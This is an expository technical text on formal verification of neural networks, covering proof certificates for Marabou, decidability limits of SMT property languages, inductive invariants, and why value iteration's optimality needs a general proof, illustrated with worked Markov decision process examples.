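Deleting the unused lemmas, without the further step, eliminated the memory failures on ACAS Xu. Marabou then proved 107 properties instead of 82, but 29 queries still timed out after five hours. Verification that produces a checkable proof is still much slower than verification that doesn't. The fastest verifiers in the 2026 competition settled every ACAS Xu query within two minutes, without producing certificates.

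Producing proofs also limits the size of the network. The experiments included every competition benchmark that the proof-producing version of Marabou could reasonably handle, and the largest network among them was the digit classifier, with 1,750 hidden nodes. This version does not yet support the linear relaxations that the fastest tools depend on.

*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to handle larger networks. The method merges nodes with similar ranges of values to produce a smaller, abstract network. To account for the error, it replaces some constants with intervals wide enough that the abstract network's possible outputs always include the original output. The certificate proves both that the property holds for the abstract network and that the abstract network covers the original. If the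 abstract network has a violation that the original does not, the method makes the abstraction more precise and repeats the proof attempt. Elboher and colleagues expect the proofs to be much smaller, but they have not yet measured this.

### Checking the checker

With a certificate, the engineer has to trust the checker instead of the solver. The checker is far simpler, but Marabou's own version is an ordinary program that could still contain bugs. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the checker in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover, and proves that if this version accepts a certificate, the query has no solution.

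This is probably the strongest assurance available for an UNSAT answer, but it does not yet cover everything that Marabou produces. In their 2025 paper, Isac and colleagues list checking the lemmas about tightened bounds as future work for this kind of checker. The competition does not require certificates, but its organisers describe mandatory UNSAT proofs as a long-term goal.

### What a checked certificate leaves open

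Marabou simplifies each query before it starts recording a proof, and in the 2022 version the certificate did not cover that step. A bug there could change the engineer's query, and the solver could then correctly prove that the changed query has no solution. Certificates also don't cover rounding when the network runs, because they apply to the network as an exact mathematical function.

A checker also cannot determine whether the engineer specified the intended property. Suppose an ACAS Xu network expects angles in radians and someone enters the range in degrees. The solver may return UNSAT with a valid certificate, but for a set of encounters unrelated to the intended rule.

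An even simpler mistake is to swap two limits, so that a distance must be at least 1,800 feet and at most 1,500. No input satisfies this, so the query is UNSAT for any network and any forbidden advisory. In the format used by Isac and colleagues, the certificate would contain only the name of the variable with contradictory bounds. The checker would be correct to accept it, but the certificate proves nothing about the network's advice.

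## Which properties a solver can state, and which it can decide

Almost every query so far concerns a fixed network that runs once. Engineers also want proofs about controllers that run indefinitely and about algorithms that accept inputs of any size. An SMT solver may be unable to handle such a property for any of three reasons. The solver's input language may have no way to express the property. The language may be able to express it but be so rich that no algorithm can decide every formula in it. Or an algorithm may exist but take too long to be useful.

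A missing construct is often a limit of one file format rather than of SMT solvers in general. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the original VNN-LIB as a subset of quantifier-free linear real arithmetic, which is a small part of SMT-LIB, the language that general SMT solvers read. An engineer who could not describe two networks in VNN-LIB could still write both as equations in SMT-LIB.

Undecidability is a property of a whole class of formulas, and individual formulas in it can be trivial. Whole-number arithmetic with multiplication is undecidable, but a solver can easily prove that x · x is never negative.

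Decidability does not guarantee a fast answer. If an ACAS Xu network receives its five inputs as 32-bit numbers, there are 2¹⁶⁰ possible inputs, or about 10⁴⁸. A program that tried them all would settle any question about the network's advice, but it would take far too long to run.

The table lists languages for stating properties, roughly from the most limited to the richest.

| Language | Example of a property | Decidable? |
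|---|---|---|
| Linear arithmetic over the reals, without quantifiers | A ReLU network is robust at one input | Yes |
| The same, with alternating quantifiers | Every output value comes from some input | Yes |
| Polynomial arithmetic over the reals | No network of a given shape computes a given function | Yes |
| The same, with the exponential function | A sigmoid network is robust at one input | Unknown in general |
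| Polynomial arithmetic over the whole numbers | An equation has no whole-number solution | No |
| Recursive functions on data of any size | A controller stays safe forever | No |

### Linear arithmetic and alternating quantifiers

Robustness and monotonicity queries about a fixed ReLU network need no quantifiers. The solver searches for one list of numbers, and this search problem is decidable and NP-complete.

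Bollig gives two properties that look alike but differ in difficulty. A network is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. A violation is two different inputs with the same output, so the solver is again searching for a list of numbers. A network is surjective if, for every output y, there is an input x that produces it. A violation is a y that no x produces, so the solver must find a y and then rule out every x. The same pattern arises when an engineer asks whether, for every encounter in some region, there is a change of speed of at most 50 feet per second that would bring the advice back to "clear of conflict".

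Such formulas remain decidable because an algorithm can remove the quantifiers one at a time. For example, suppose a network computes the absolute value of x. The formula "there is an x with |x| = y" splits into two cases. If x is at least 0, then x = y, which is possible exactly when y ≥ 0. If x is negative, then −x = y, which is possible exactly when y > 0. Together the cases give y ≥ 0, which does not contain x. Surjectivity then becomes "for every y, y ≥ 0", which is false because y could be −1. This technique, called quantifier elimination, works for all of linear real arithmetic, however often "for every" and "there exists" alternate.

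But each elimination can make the formula much longer. Bollig's own proof uses automata, where removing a quantifier and then negating the result can also make the automaton exponentially larger. The best general bound Bollig cites on the size of these automata is doubly exponential, meaning it grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ. For n = 5 that is about 4 billion, and for n = 6 about 18 billion billion.

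Most properties that people want from a network do not need alternation. Bollig gives formulas for fairness (changing a sensitive feature such as gender never changes the decision), for the equivalence of two networks, and for a network that sorts its inputs. The sorting formula requires the outputs to be a rearrangement of the inputs in increasing order, and it lists every possible rearrangement, of which there are 3,628,800 for ten inputs. A more careful encoding is far shorter, but every version fixes the number of inputs in advance.

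### Multiplying one variable by another

Queries with unknown weights or limits on straight-line distance require multiplying variables together. Alfred Tarski proved in 1951 that real arithmetic with addition and multiplication also allows quantifier elimination and is therefore decidable. For example, "there is an x with x² + bx + c = 0" holds exactly when b² ≥ 4c.

Polynomial arithmetic can express statements about infinitely many networks at once. Consider the function XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 if both inputs are 0 or both are 1. A network with one hidden ReLU node has the form

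y = c · ReLU(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + b) + d.

The query is whether some choice of a₁, a₂, b, c and d gives the right output for all four inputs. It is UNSAT, so no network of this shape computes XOR. As the sum a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ increases, the output either never falls or never rises. Suppose it never falls. The input (1, 0) must give a higher output than (0, 0), so a₁ must be positive. But (0, 1) must give a higher output than (1, 1), so a₁ must be negative. The same contradiction arises if the output never rises.

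Five unknowns are manageable, but the same question about a network the shape of ACAS Xu would have about 13,000. Bollig notes that the running time of Tarski's original algorithm was nonelementary, meaning that no fixed tower of exponentials bounds it. Later algorithms reduced this to doubly exponential time. Questions of the form "are there weights such that, for every input in a region, the output is safe?" alternate only once, from "there are" to "for every". *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a result that places sentences of this form about real numbers in the counting hierarchy, a family of problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory but may still need exponential time.

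### Sigmoid networks and the exponential function problem

Many networks use activation functions that contain exponentials. The sigmoid, σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ), rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and tanh has a similar shape between −1 and 1. Softmax divides the exponential of each score in a list by the sum of all the exponentials, so its outputs are positive and add up to 1.

A softmax at the end of a classifier keeps the scores in the same order, so an engineer who wants to know only which class scores highest can leave it out of the query. But a softmax inside the network, as in the attention layers of a transformer, has to be included.

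Tarski asked whether real arithmetic remains decidable when the exponential function is added, and the question is still open. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that it does if Schanuel's conjecture is true. The real form of the conjecture concerns any n real numbers whose integer multiples sum to 0 only when every multiplier is 0. The conjecture is that among these numbers and their n exponentials, there are n that together satisfy no nontrivial polynomial equation with rational coefficients.

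A program can show that two expressions differ by calculating enough digits of each, but no number of digits can show that they are exactly equal. The program needs another way to recognise equality, and Schanuel's conjecture matters because it limits the coincidental equalities that can occur.

A new proof by Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, also depends on Schanuel's conjecture. They give a list of axioms, mainly that the exponential function is its own derivative and that every bounded set a formula can describe has a least upper bound. If the conjecture holds, every sentence in the language can be proved or disproved from these axioms, so a program could decide any sentence by searching through all possible proofs. Berarducci and Gallinaro also recall that decidability is equivalent to a weaker form of the conjecture, so nobody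 can answer yes to Tarski's question without proving at least that weaker form. *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture* (October 2026) still treats the conjecture as unproved. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) describes polynomial arithmetic as the only known decidable case in its family of "tame" structures, in which a formula about one real number can pick out only finitely many points and intervals.

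*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) connects the verification of sigmoid networks to the decidability of real arithmetic with exponentials. One direction of the connection is simple, because the constraint y = σ(x) is equivalent to (eˣ + 1) · y = eˣ. Any algorithm that decides real arithmetic with exponentials would therefore also verify sigmoid networks.

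For the other direction, Isac and colleagues suppose that someone has a complete verifier for networks that mix ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a rarer function, NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1). Such a verifier could also handle logarithms. A query can run a function backwards by fixing a node's output and leaving its input free, and for any x between 0 and 1,

σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x)
= [ln x − ln(1 − x)] − [ln(1 + x) − ln(1 − x)] + ln(1 + x)
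= ln x.

For x ≥ 1, NLReLU(x − 1) equals ln x. Logarithms can express multiplication, because for positive numbers a · b = c exactly when ln a + ln b = ln c. Using Macintyre and Wilkie's results, a complete verifier for these mixed networks could then decide every sentence of real arithmetic with exponentials. Such a verifier can therefore exist exactly if that arithmetic is decidable, which is the question Tarski asked.

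This second direction relies on NLReLU, which few networks use. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, a positive answer to Tarski's question would be enough, but nobody has shown that it is necessary. *Verisig* (2018) proves that sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer are decidable, under mild assumptions about their parameters.

The open question also matters less in practice because approximation can settle most queries. Suppose the output of a sigmoid network must stay below 0.7. A sufficiently accurate calculation settles the query unless the true maximum is exactly 0.7. *Verisig* points out that the problem becomes decidable if one relaxes every constraint by a small fixed amount. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that estimating the range of a network's output to within a tolerance is NP-complete for sigmoids as well as for ReLUs. Most verifiers already enclose sigmoids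 between straight lines, which is sound, but in 2023 Isac and colleagues knew of no algorithm that always finishes with the right answer for sigmoid networks.

Real arithmetic is undecidable when it includes the exponential function, the sine function and the constants π and log 2. Sine is 0 at exactly the integer multiples of π, so a formula can use it to pick out the integers.

### Whole numbers

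Whole numbers are harder to reason about than real numbers. The equation x³ + y³ + z³ = 42 can be written in one line of SMT-LIB. It is easy to solve over the reals, since x can be the cube root of 42 and y and z can be 0. Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found the first whole-number solution in 2019 after a large computer search, and each of its three numbers has 17 digits.

Presburger arithmetic, which can add and compare whole numbers but not multiply them, is decidable. Bollig notes, with reference to Kurt Gödel, that including multiplication makes whole-number arithmetic undecidable. By 1970, mathematicians had proved that even the problem of whether a single polynomial equation has a whole-number solution is undecidable. A program that tries every combination of whole numbers will eventually find a solution if one exists, but will otherwise run forever. In principle, a solver can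 therefore always answer SAT when there is a solution, but it cannot always answer UNSAT when there is none.

Limiting the size of the whole numbers, as quantized networks do, restores decidability because only finitely many cases remain. However, Isac and colleagues report that verifying quantized networks against properties of individual bits is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This is probably harder than verifying an idealised ReLU network, so using the numbers a machine actually stores can make verification more difficult.

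### Data of any size

SMT-LIB also has arrays, lists, trees and recursive functions, so it can describe a whole algorithm. For example, a user can define a function that sorts a list, then state that its result is in order for every list, whatever its length. Formulas about arrays and lists are decidable if they contain no quantifiers or recursive functions.

Recursive functions remove that guarantee. With them, a formula can describe the run of any program, so an algorithm that decided every such formula would also decide whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

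Verification problems can become undecidable when neural networks work on inputs of unlimited length or interact with their surroundings. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries its hidden values forward. Bollig gives a proof that the emptiness problem for recurrent networks, which asks whether a network accepts any sequence, is undecidable. Isac and colleagues cite similar results for some graph neural networks and for systems in which a ReLU network repeatedly chooses actions, when the property is written in CTL, a language for statements about all possible futures.

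### Induction: ten steps and forever

Suppose that a controller slows a vehicle in front of a wall. Let d be the distance to the wall, and v the distance that the vehicle covers in one step. At each step,

d′ = d − v
v′ = ½ · ReLU(d′).

The vehicle starts with d = 10 and v = 0. It is safe as long as d ≥ 0.

To check ten steps, a user can write the two equations ten times, with fresh variables each time, and ask whether d is ever negative. The query has ten ReLUs and is UNSAT. With a controller the size of an ACAS Xu network, ten steps would need 3,000 ReLUs. The query would still be decidable as long as the vehicle's own motion is linear, but solving it might take far too long.

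No number of copies covers every future step, so the proof needs induction. The property holds at the start, so the remaining task is to show that no step leads from a safe state (d ≥ 0) to an unsafe one (d′ < 0). The query combines these two conditions, and the solver returns SAT, for example with d = 1 and v = 5, which gives d′ = −4. The vehicle never reaches that state, because it is never that fast so close to the wall, but the query does not exclude it.

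A stronger statement solves the problem:

d ≥ 0 and v ≤ d.

The statement v ≤ d holds at the start, since 0 ≤ 10. If it holds before a step, then d′ = d − v is at least 0. The new speed v′ is half of d′, so v′ ≤ d′ and the statement still holds after the step. The query for a step that breaks it is therefore UNSAT. Two small queries, which a solver like Reluplex can easily handle, prove safety for any number of steps.

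A statement that carries over from each step to the next is an inductive invariant. The original property mentions only the distance, and someone had to think of adding a condition on the speed. Finding an invariant is the main obstacle to proving properties of algorithms automatically. When Reluplex splits on a node, it has two cases, fixed by the network's structure, whereas an invariant can be any formula. A program could try every formula in its language and would eventually find an invariant if there were one. But the number of candidates grows very quickly with their length, and if the language contains no invariant, the search never ends.

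### What solvers can do about it

Some methods do not require an extra condition to be invented. One of them, k-induction, assumes that the property held for several steps in a row and tries to prove that it holds at the next. In the example, two steps are enough. If d and d′ are both at least 0, then v′ is half of d′, so the next distance, d′ − v′, is also half of d′ and cannot be negative. The solver proves this without a condition on the speed. The method fails when the system has unreachable states from which it could run safely for arbitrarily long and then crash, because no fixed number of steps excludes them.

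Another approach is to give the solver the form of the invariant and let it find the numbers. For example, a person might guess that the speed is at most some multiple of the distance, v ≤ k · d. The solver then has to find a k such that whenever the bound holds in one state, it also holds in the next. Any k from ½ to 1 works. If k is above 1, the vehicle can reach the wall and pass it, and if k is below ½, the controller soon exceeds the bound. Finding k is a problem in polynomial arithmetic with one alternation of quantifiers, so it is decidable. But a person still has to guess the form, and if no invariant has that form, the solver can only report that the guess was wrong. Spacer, an engine in the SMT solver Z3, goes further and builds loop invariants from its failed proof attempts, but it may run forever.

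The solver cvc5 has an optional form of induction for lists and other recursive data. When it searches for a list that violates a property, it can assume that all smaller lists satisfy the property, including the list's tail (everything after the first item). This is often enough to prove simple theorems.

Induction on the list alone does not prove that reversing a list twice restores the original. The usual definition reverses a list by reversing its tail and then adding the first item at the end. For a list with first item x and tail t, the solver may assume that reversing t twice gives t. But it has to simplify the reverse of a longer list, the reversed t with x added at the end, and the assumption does not apply to that list. The proof also needs the fact that reversing a list ending in x gives x followed by the reverse of the rest, which requires a separate induction. cvc5 has an option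 that generates candidate facts of this kind and tries to prove them. The number of candidates rises steeply with their length, so the option helps mainly when the missing fact is short.

Quantifiers are difficult for solvers even without induction. When a formula contains the assumption "for every i, P(i)", a solver typically substitutes particular terms for i and checks whether the results lead to a contradiction. It can miss the proof if it tries too few terms, or generate more formulas than it can handle if it tries too many. Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, ran into this problem while checking part of VERAPAK, a neural network verifier that cuts boxes of inputs into smaller boxes. A carelessly designed tool of this kind can keep cutting the same region near a decision boundary forever.

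Davis and colleagues modelled this part in Dafny, a programming language that passes its proof obligations to the SMT solver Z3. They proved that the process ends and that the cutting is correct, for boxes with any number of dimensions. These are program-level properties, and Z3 did the final reasoning, but only after the researchers had adapted the problem to it. They stored the bounds in one flat list, which needed only a single quantifier, because nested lists would have required nested quantifiers, and those often make Z3 generate too many instances and run out of time. They also supplied specific values for some "there exists" claims, and used exact real numbers because reasoning about floating point was too slow. Dafny users have to write the more difficult loop invariants themselves.

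### Does training converge?

Proving that training converges raises several of these difficulties at once. In a simple case, gradient descent adjusts a single weight w to minimise w², with a step size of 0.1. The slope is 2w, so each step replaces w with w − 0.2w, which is 0.8w. Linear arithmetic can prove that the size of w shrinks by a fifth at every step.

Convergence is a stronger property. It requires that for every tolerance ε above 0, w stays within ε of 0 after some number of steps. To prove it, one first shows by induction that after n steps the size of w is 0.8ⁿ times its starting value, and then that 0.8ⁿ eventually falls below any ε. SMT-LIB can express all of this, using a recursive function for 0.8ⁿ, but a solver would probably not find the proof without being given those intermediate statements.

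A general theorem would cover a whole class of loss functions instead of just w². Its variables would range over functions, while in most SMT formulas they range over numbers, arrays and other data. A user can still state such a theorem correctly, because cvc5 accepts some formulas with variables for functions, and other solvers let users describe functions indirectly through axioms. But the solver has little chance of proving the theorem without help.

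A theorem also has to be true to be proved, so no tool can prove that training a neural network always finds the best weights. Gradient descent with a suitable step size does approach the lowest value of a convex function, whose graph curves upwards like a bowl, whenever the function has a lowest point. But the loss of an ordinary neural network is not convex, and training can settle on weights that are not the best.

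## Why a solver does not prove value iteration optimal

*Formally Verified Solution Methods for Markov Decision Processes* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2022) uses value iteration to illustrate the limits of SMT solvers. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz write that a solver can prove a network robust without help but cannot prove that a given implementation of value iteration computes an optimal policy. They mention this in passing and give no experiment or impossibility proof. The claim holds for the general theorem, but a solver can prove many facts about value iteration on one process and, in principle, some facts about every process of a given size.

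### The theorem, stated exactly

A finite Markov decision process has finitely many states and actions, with at least one action available in every state. Let r(s, a) be the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) the probability that the next state is s′. A penalty, as in the aircraft models, is a negative reward.

The process runs forever, so the rewards could add up to infinity. A discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, prevents this by multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away counts for about 0.35.

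A policy π chooses an action at every step. Its value V^π(s) is the expected sum of discounted rewards starting from state s. The optimal value V*(s) is the highest value any policy can achieve from s.

The Bellman operator B takes an estimate v(s) of each state's value and returns a new estimate:

(Bv)(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) ]

The sum runs over all next states s′. Value iteration starts from any estimate v₀, often all zeros, and applies B repeatedly, giving v₁ = Bv₀, v₂ = Bv₁ and so on. A policy is greedy for v if, in every state, it picks an action that attains the maximum.

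The theorem is then:

For every finite Markov decision process, every γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1 and every starting estimate v₀, the iterates vₙ converge to V*, and every policy that is greedy for V* has the value V* in every state.

The iterates usually approach V* without reaching it, so a program has to stop early. The programs that Schäffeler and Abdulaziz study stop once two successive iterates differ by less than ε(1 − γ)/(2γ) in every state, and then return a policy whose value is within ε of the optimum.

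### A process with two states

Suppose that in state s₀, the action "stay" gives a reward of 1 and keeps the agent in s₀, while "go" gives a reward of 0 and leads to s₁. In s₁, the only action gives a reward of 2 and keeps the agent there. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

From s₁ the total is 2 + 0.9 · 2 + 0.81 · 2 + …, which is 20. Staying in s₀ forever earns 10, and going at once earns 0.9 · 20 = 18. The optimal values are therefore (18, 20), and the best policy is to go. If x and y are the estimates for s₀ and s₁, the Bellman operator is

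B(x, y) = (max(1 + 0.9x, 0.9y), 2 + 0.9y).

| n | Estimate vₙ | Error in s₀ | Error in s₁ | Greedy action in s₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 18 | 20 | stay |
| 1 | (1, 2) | 17 | 18 | stay |
| 2 | (1.9, 3.8) | 16.1 | 16.2 | go |
| 3 | (3.42, 5.42) | 14.58 | 14.58 | go |
| 4 | (4.878, 6.878) | 13.122 | 13.122 | go |

From the third step on, both errors equal 20 · 0.9ⁿ. They fall below 0.01 only after 73 steps, although the greedy policy is already correct at v₂. With ε = 0.05, the stopping rule ends the run after 64 steps.

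### What a solver can prove about one process

The optimal values have to satisfy the Bellman equation v = Bv. For (18, 20), the check takes two lines:

max(1 + 0.9 · 18, 0.9 · 20) = max(17.2, 18) = 18
2 + 0.9 · 20 = 20

A solver can also prove that no other pair satisfies the equation. The query leaves x and y unknown and excludes (18, 20). The second line forces y to be 20, so x is the larger of 1 + 0.9x and 18. If x equalled 1 + 0.9x, it would be 10, which is less than 18. So x must be 18, and the query is UNSAT because it excludes that pair.

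Statements about several steps are also within reach, because value iteration on a fixed process is a ReLU network. Since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), one step of the example is

x′ = 0.9y + ReLU(1 + 0.9x − 0.9y)
y′ = 2 + 0.9y.

When a state has more than two actions, the comparison must be repeated, and *Deep neural networks can provably solve Bellman equations for Markov decision processes* (2025) arranges the comparisons in rounds of pairs.

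Three steps of the example form a network with two inputs, two outputs and three ReLUs. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether both errors are at most 14.58 after three steps from any start between (0, 0) and (20, 20). The solver searches for a start that leaves a larger error. There are at most eight combinations of active and inactive ReLUs to check, and the solver returns UNSAT, so no such start exists. The bound of 14.58 cannot be reduced, because every start with y = 0 leaves an error of exactly 14.58 in s₁.

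This query can also be answered by running value iteration from only the two extreme corners, because raising an estimate never lowers the result of a Bellman step. Starting from (0, 0) gives (3.42, 5.42), and starting from (20, 20) gives (18, 20). Every other start in the square gives a result between these two.

The correspondence also works in reverse. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos (2025), in *Relu and softplus neural nets as zero-sum turn-based games*, turn any ReLU network into a game in which one player tries to maximise the total reward and the other to minimise it. Each node becomes two states, one for each player, and the player whose turn it is either stops or continues. The weights, suitably scaled, become transition probabilities, and a negative weight passes the turn to the other player. Evaluating the network gives the same numbers as working backwards through the game with a Bellman-type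 recursion. If all the weights are positive, only one player moves, and the game is a Markov decision process.

A robustness query and a query about a few Bellman steps are therefore closely related. But the game lasts only as many stages as the network has layers, so it has no infinite horizon. Its discount factors can also exceed 1, so errors need not shrink from one stage to the next.

Size also limits this approach. The ACAS Xu table has 120 million grid points and five advisories. If every advisory is available at every point, each step needs four comparisons per point, or 480 million ReLUs in all, whereas an entire ACAS Xu network has 300.

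### Every process of one size

A solver can also reason about probabilities that nobody has specified. Suppose "go" succeeds only with probability p and otherwise leaves the process in s₀. The value x of always trying to go then satisfies

x = 0.9 · (20p + (1 − p)x), so x = 18p/(0.1 + 0.9p).

Staying forever is worth 10, so going is better exactly when p is above 1/9. To prove this, the solver searches for a p above 1/9 for which x is at most 10. The equation multiplies the unknowns p and x, so the problem belongs to polynomial arithmetic, which is decidable.

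Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022) survey queries of this kind in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*, mostly for Markov chains, which are decision processes with only one action in each state. In one encoding, each state has a variable and an equation, so the formula's length grows in proportion to the chain's size. One question is whether the unknown probabilities can be chosen so that a chain reaches its target with at least a given probability. Answering it is as hard as solving polynomial constraints over the real numbers in general, which is at least as hard as every problem in NP but can be done with a polynomial amount of memory. Jansen and colleagues report that specialised methods have analysed models with millions of states and thousands of unknown parameters.

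In principle, one query can even cover every process with a given number of states and actions. For two states with two actions each, the query has 13 unknowns:

- four transition probabilities, one for each pair of a state and an action;
- four rewards;
- the discount factor γ;
- two values v that solve the Bellman equation;
- two values w of a rival policy, which in each state satisfy the equation for one of the actions.

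The property is violated if w exceeds v in at least one state. The query is UNSAT, so no policy that always takes the same action in the same state can exceed v in any state. With ten states and five actions, the same query has 521 unknowns. It is still decidable, but general methods for polynomial arithmetic could take far too long.

A person can prove this fact for all sizes at once. Suppose the rival's lead over v is largest in some state, where it equals d > 0. The maximum in the Bellman equation includes the rival's action in that state, so the rival's lead there is at most γ times its average lead in the next states. That average is at most d, so d ≤ γd, which is impossible when γ is below 1. This argument does not depend on the number of states, whereas a fixed-size query has to be solved again for each size, and no finite series of such queries covers them all.

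Increasing the number of steps does not prove the general theorem either. If the reward in s₁ is 1.12 instead of 2, going is worth 10.08, only slightly more than staying. Value iteration from (0, 0) then first produces an estimate with the optimal greedy policy at v₂₅. As the reward falls toward 10/9, where the two policies are equally good, the number of steps needed grows without limit. So even for two states, no fixed number of steps is enough to find the optimal policy in every process.

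### The general proof

*CertRL* (Vajjha, Shinnar and colleagues, 2020) builds the proof from a few short facts about the Bellman operator. It measures the distance between two estimates, ‖v − w‖, as their largest difference in any state. The same norm defines the box in a robustness query.

The proof starts from the fact that taking a maximum never enlarges differences. If each number in one list is within d of the corresponding number in another, the two lists' maxima are also within d of each other. In the example, the two actions in s₀ give 17.2 and 18 for the estimates (18, 20), and 1 and 0 for the estimates (0, 0). The corresponding numbers differ by up to 18, while the maxima, 18 and 1, differ by 17.

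A solver can prove this for two actions with linear arithmetic, but the statement for any number of actions needs a quantifier. A user could describe the two maxima with axioms such as "f(a) is at most f(a*) for every action a", where a* is the best action. A solver would probably then find the short proof, because it only has to apply the axioms to a*. But those axioms assume that a best action exists, and proving that every finite set of numbers has a largest member takes induction on the size of the set.

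It follows that a Bellman step brings estimates closer together. Apply B to two estimates v and w. For any one action the reward is the same in both cases and cancels, which leaves γ times a weighted average of the differences between v and w. That is at most γ‖v − w‖, and the maximum does not enlarge it. So

‖Bv − Bw‖ ≤ γ‖v − w‖.

An operator with this property for some γ below 1 is a contraction. If the numbers of states and actions are fixed, the inequality is a decidable statement of polynomial arithmetic, or of linear arithmetic if the probabilities and γ are also given. The general version contains a sum over an unspecified number of states, and proving properties of that sum again requires induction.

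Banach's fixed-point theorem states that a contraction has exactly one fixed point (a v with Bv = v) and that its iterates converge to it from any start. Let d be the distance from v₀ to v₁. The next step covers at most γd, the one after that at most γ²d, and by induction the step from vₙ to vₙ₊₁ covers at most γⁿd. All the steps after vₙ therefore add up to at most

γⁿd/(1 − γ).

In the example, d is 2, so this bound is 2 · 0.9ⁿ/0.1 = 20 · 0.9ⁿ, which equals the error in the table's s₁ column.

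The bound eventually falls below any tolerance, so the iterates get closer and closer together. To conclude that they have a limit, the proof uses the completeness of the real numbers, which means that the real numbers have no gaps. (Fractions do have gaps, since the sequence 1, 1.4, 1.41, 1.414, … approaches √2, which is not a fraction.) Completeness is a statement about all infinite sequences, and a list of numerical variables cannot represent an infinite sequence. The uniqueness of the fixed point is much easier to prove. If v and w were both fixed points, the distance between them would be at most γ times itself, so it would be 0.

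Banach's theorem alone does not connect the fixed point v̂ with policies. To connect them, let π be a stationary policy, meaning that its action depends only on the current state, and let B^π be the operator that takes π's action instead of maximizing over actions. The infinite sum that defines V^π satisfies V^π = B^πV^π, because the total reward equals the first reward plus γ times the total from the next state. B^π is also a contraction, so V^π is its only fixed point.

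The last property the proof needs is monotonicity. If v is at most w in every state, then Bv is at most Bw in every state, because the probabilities in the sum are never negative.

The maximum is at least the result for the action that π chooses, so V^π = B^πV^π ≤ BV^π. Applying B to both sides gives BV^π ≤ B(BV^π), and repeating this shows that the estimates never fall. They converge to v̂, so V^π ≤ v̂. In the example, staying forever has the values (10, 20), and one application of B raises them to (18, 20).

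This argument needs induction to cover every number of steps, then a limit to reach v̂. Vajjha and colleagues combine both in one rule: if F is a monotone contraction and v ≤ F(v), then v is at most the fixed point of F. After proving the rule once, they can reuse it without reasoning about tolerances and infinite sums again.

Any policy π that is greedy for v̂ achieves v̂. Its action attains the maximum in every state, so B^πv̂ = Bv̂ = v̂. The only fixed point of B^π is V^π, so V^π = v̂. The greedy policy is therefore at least as good as every other stationary policy.

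That leaves policies that depend on the past. Even the two-state example has infinitely many, such as staying for k steps and then going, which is worth 10 + 8 · 0.9ᵏ. A general policy maps histories of every length to actions, and may choose at random. Vajjha and colleagues prove their infinite-horizon result only for stationary policies, while Schäffeler and Abdulaziz cover all policies. They first show, by induction on the number of steps, that for any policy and starting state, a policy that considers only the time and the current state can produce the same probabilities of states and actions at every step.

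| Part of the proof | What a solver can settle for a fixed size | What the theorem needs beyond that |
|---|---|---|
| A maximum does not enlarge differences | The whole statement | Any number of actions |
| A Bellman step shrinks distances | The whole statement | Sums over any number of states |
| The iterates converge | The error bound after a fixed number of steps | Induction on steps, and a limit |
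| No policy beats the fixed point | The comparison with stationary policies, if their equations are given | Infinite sums, and policies that depend on the whole history |
| The greedy policy reaches the fixed point | The equation B^πv̂ = v̂ | Any number of states and actions |

The theorem has a proof of ordinary length, and a program that listed all possible proofs in a strong enough logic would eventually reach it, so nothing here proves that an SMT solver could never find the whole proof. The search is difficult in practice because a solver would have to come up with the contraction inequality, choose what to do induction on, and state the comparison between policies in a useful form. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz's claim is therefore best read as describing what current solvers can find unaided.

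### Checking each answer instead

An engineer might object that nobody needs the general theorem. An aircraft programme solves only one or a few processes, so if a simple check can confirm each answer, it does not matter whether value iteration would also work on every other process.

For discounted rewards such a check exists, and it takes only one Bellman step. If Bv ≤ v in every state, then v is an upper bound on the optimal values. If v ≤ Bv in every state, it is a lower bound. In the example,

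B(18.1, 20.1) = (18.09, 20.09)
B(17.9, 19.9) = (17.91, 19.91).

The first pair went down and the second went up, so the optimal values lie between (17.9, 19.9) and (18.1, 20.1). The check also works for a policy. Replacing the maximum with "go" in the second calculation gives the same result, so going is worth at least 17.9 from s₀. No policy is worth more than 18.1 from there, so going is within 0.2 of the best. The check does not depend on where the numbers came from, and its logic is simple enough that it does not need an SMT solver.

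In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025), Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues develop such checks for the harder case without discounting. Their certificates prove bounds on the probability of reaching a target, or on the expected reward collected on the way there.

Without a discount factor, the Bellman operator may not be a contraction, and the equation can have false solutions. Suppose a state has two actions. One loops back to the same state, and the other reaches the target with probability ½ and a dead end otherwise. The best achievable probability x is ½, but the Bellman equation is

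x = max(x, ½),

which every x from ½ to 1 satisfies. A checker that accepted x = 1 because Bv is no smaller than v would certify a wrong answer.

Chatterjee and colleagues rule this out by assigning each state a whole number that bounds its distance from the target. Only actions that support the claimed probability may count toward this distance. For x = 1, the only such action is the loop, which never gets closer to the target, so no finite distance passes the check. For x = ½, the other action also qualifies and can reach the target in one step, so the certificate is valid. For upper bounds on the probability, the condition Bv ≤ v is enough without distances.

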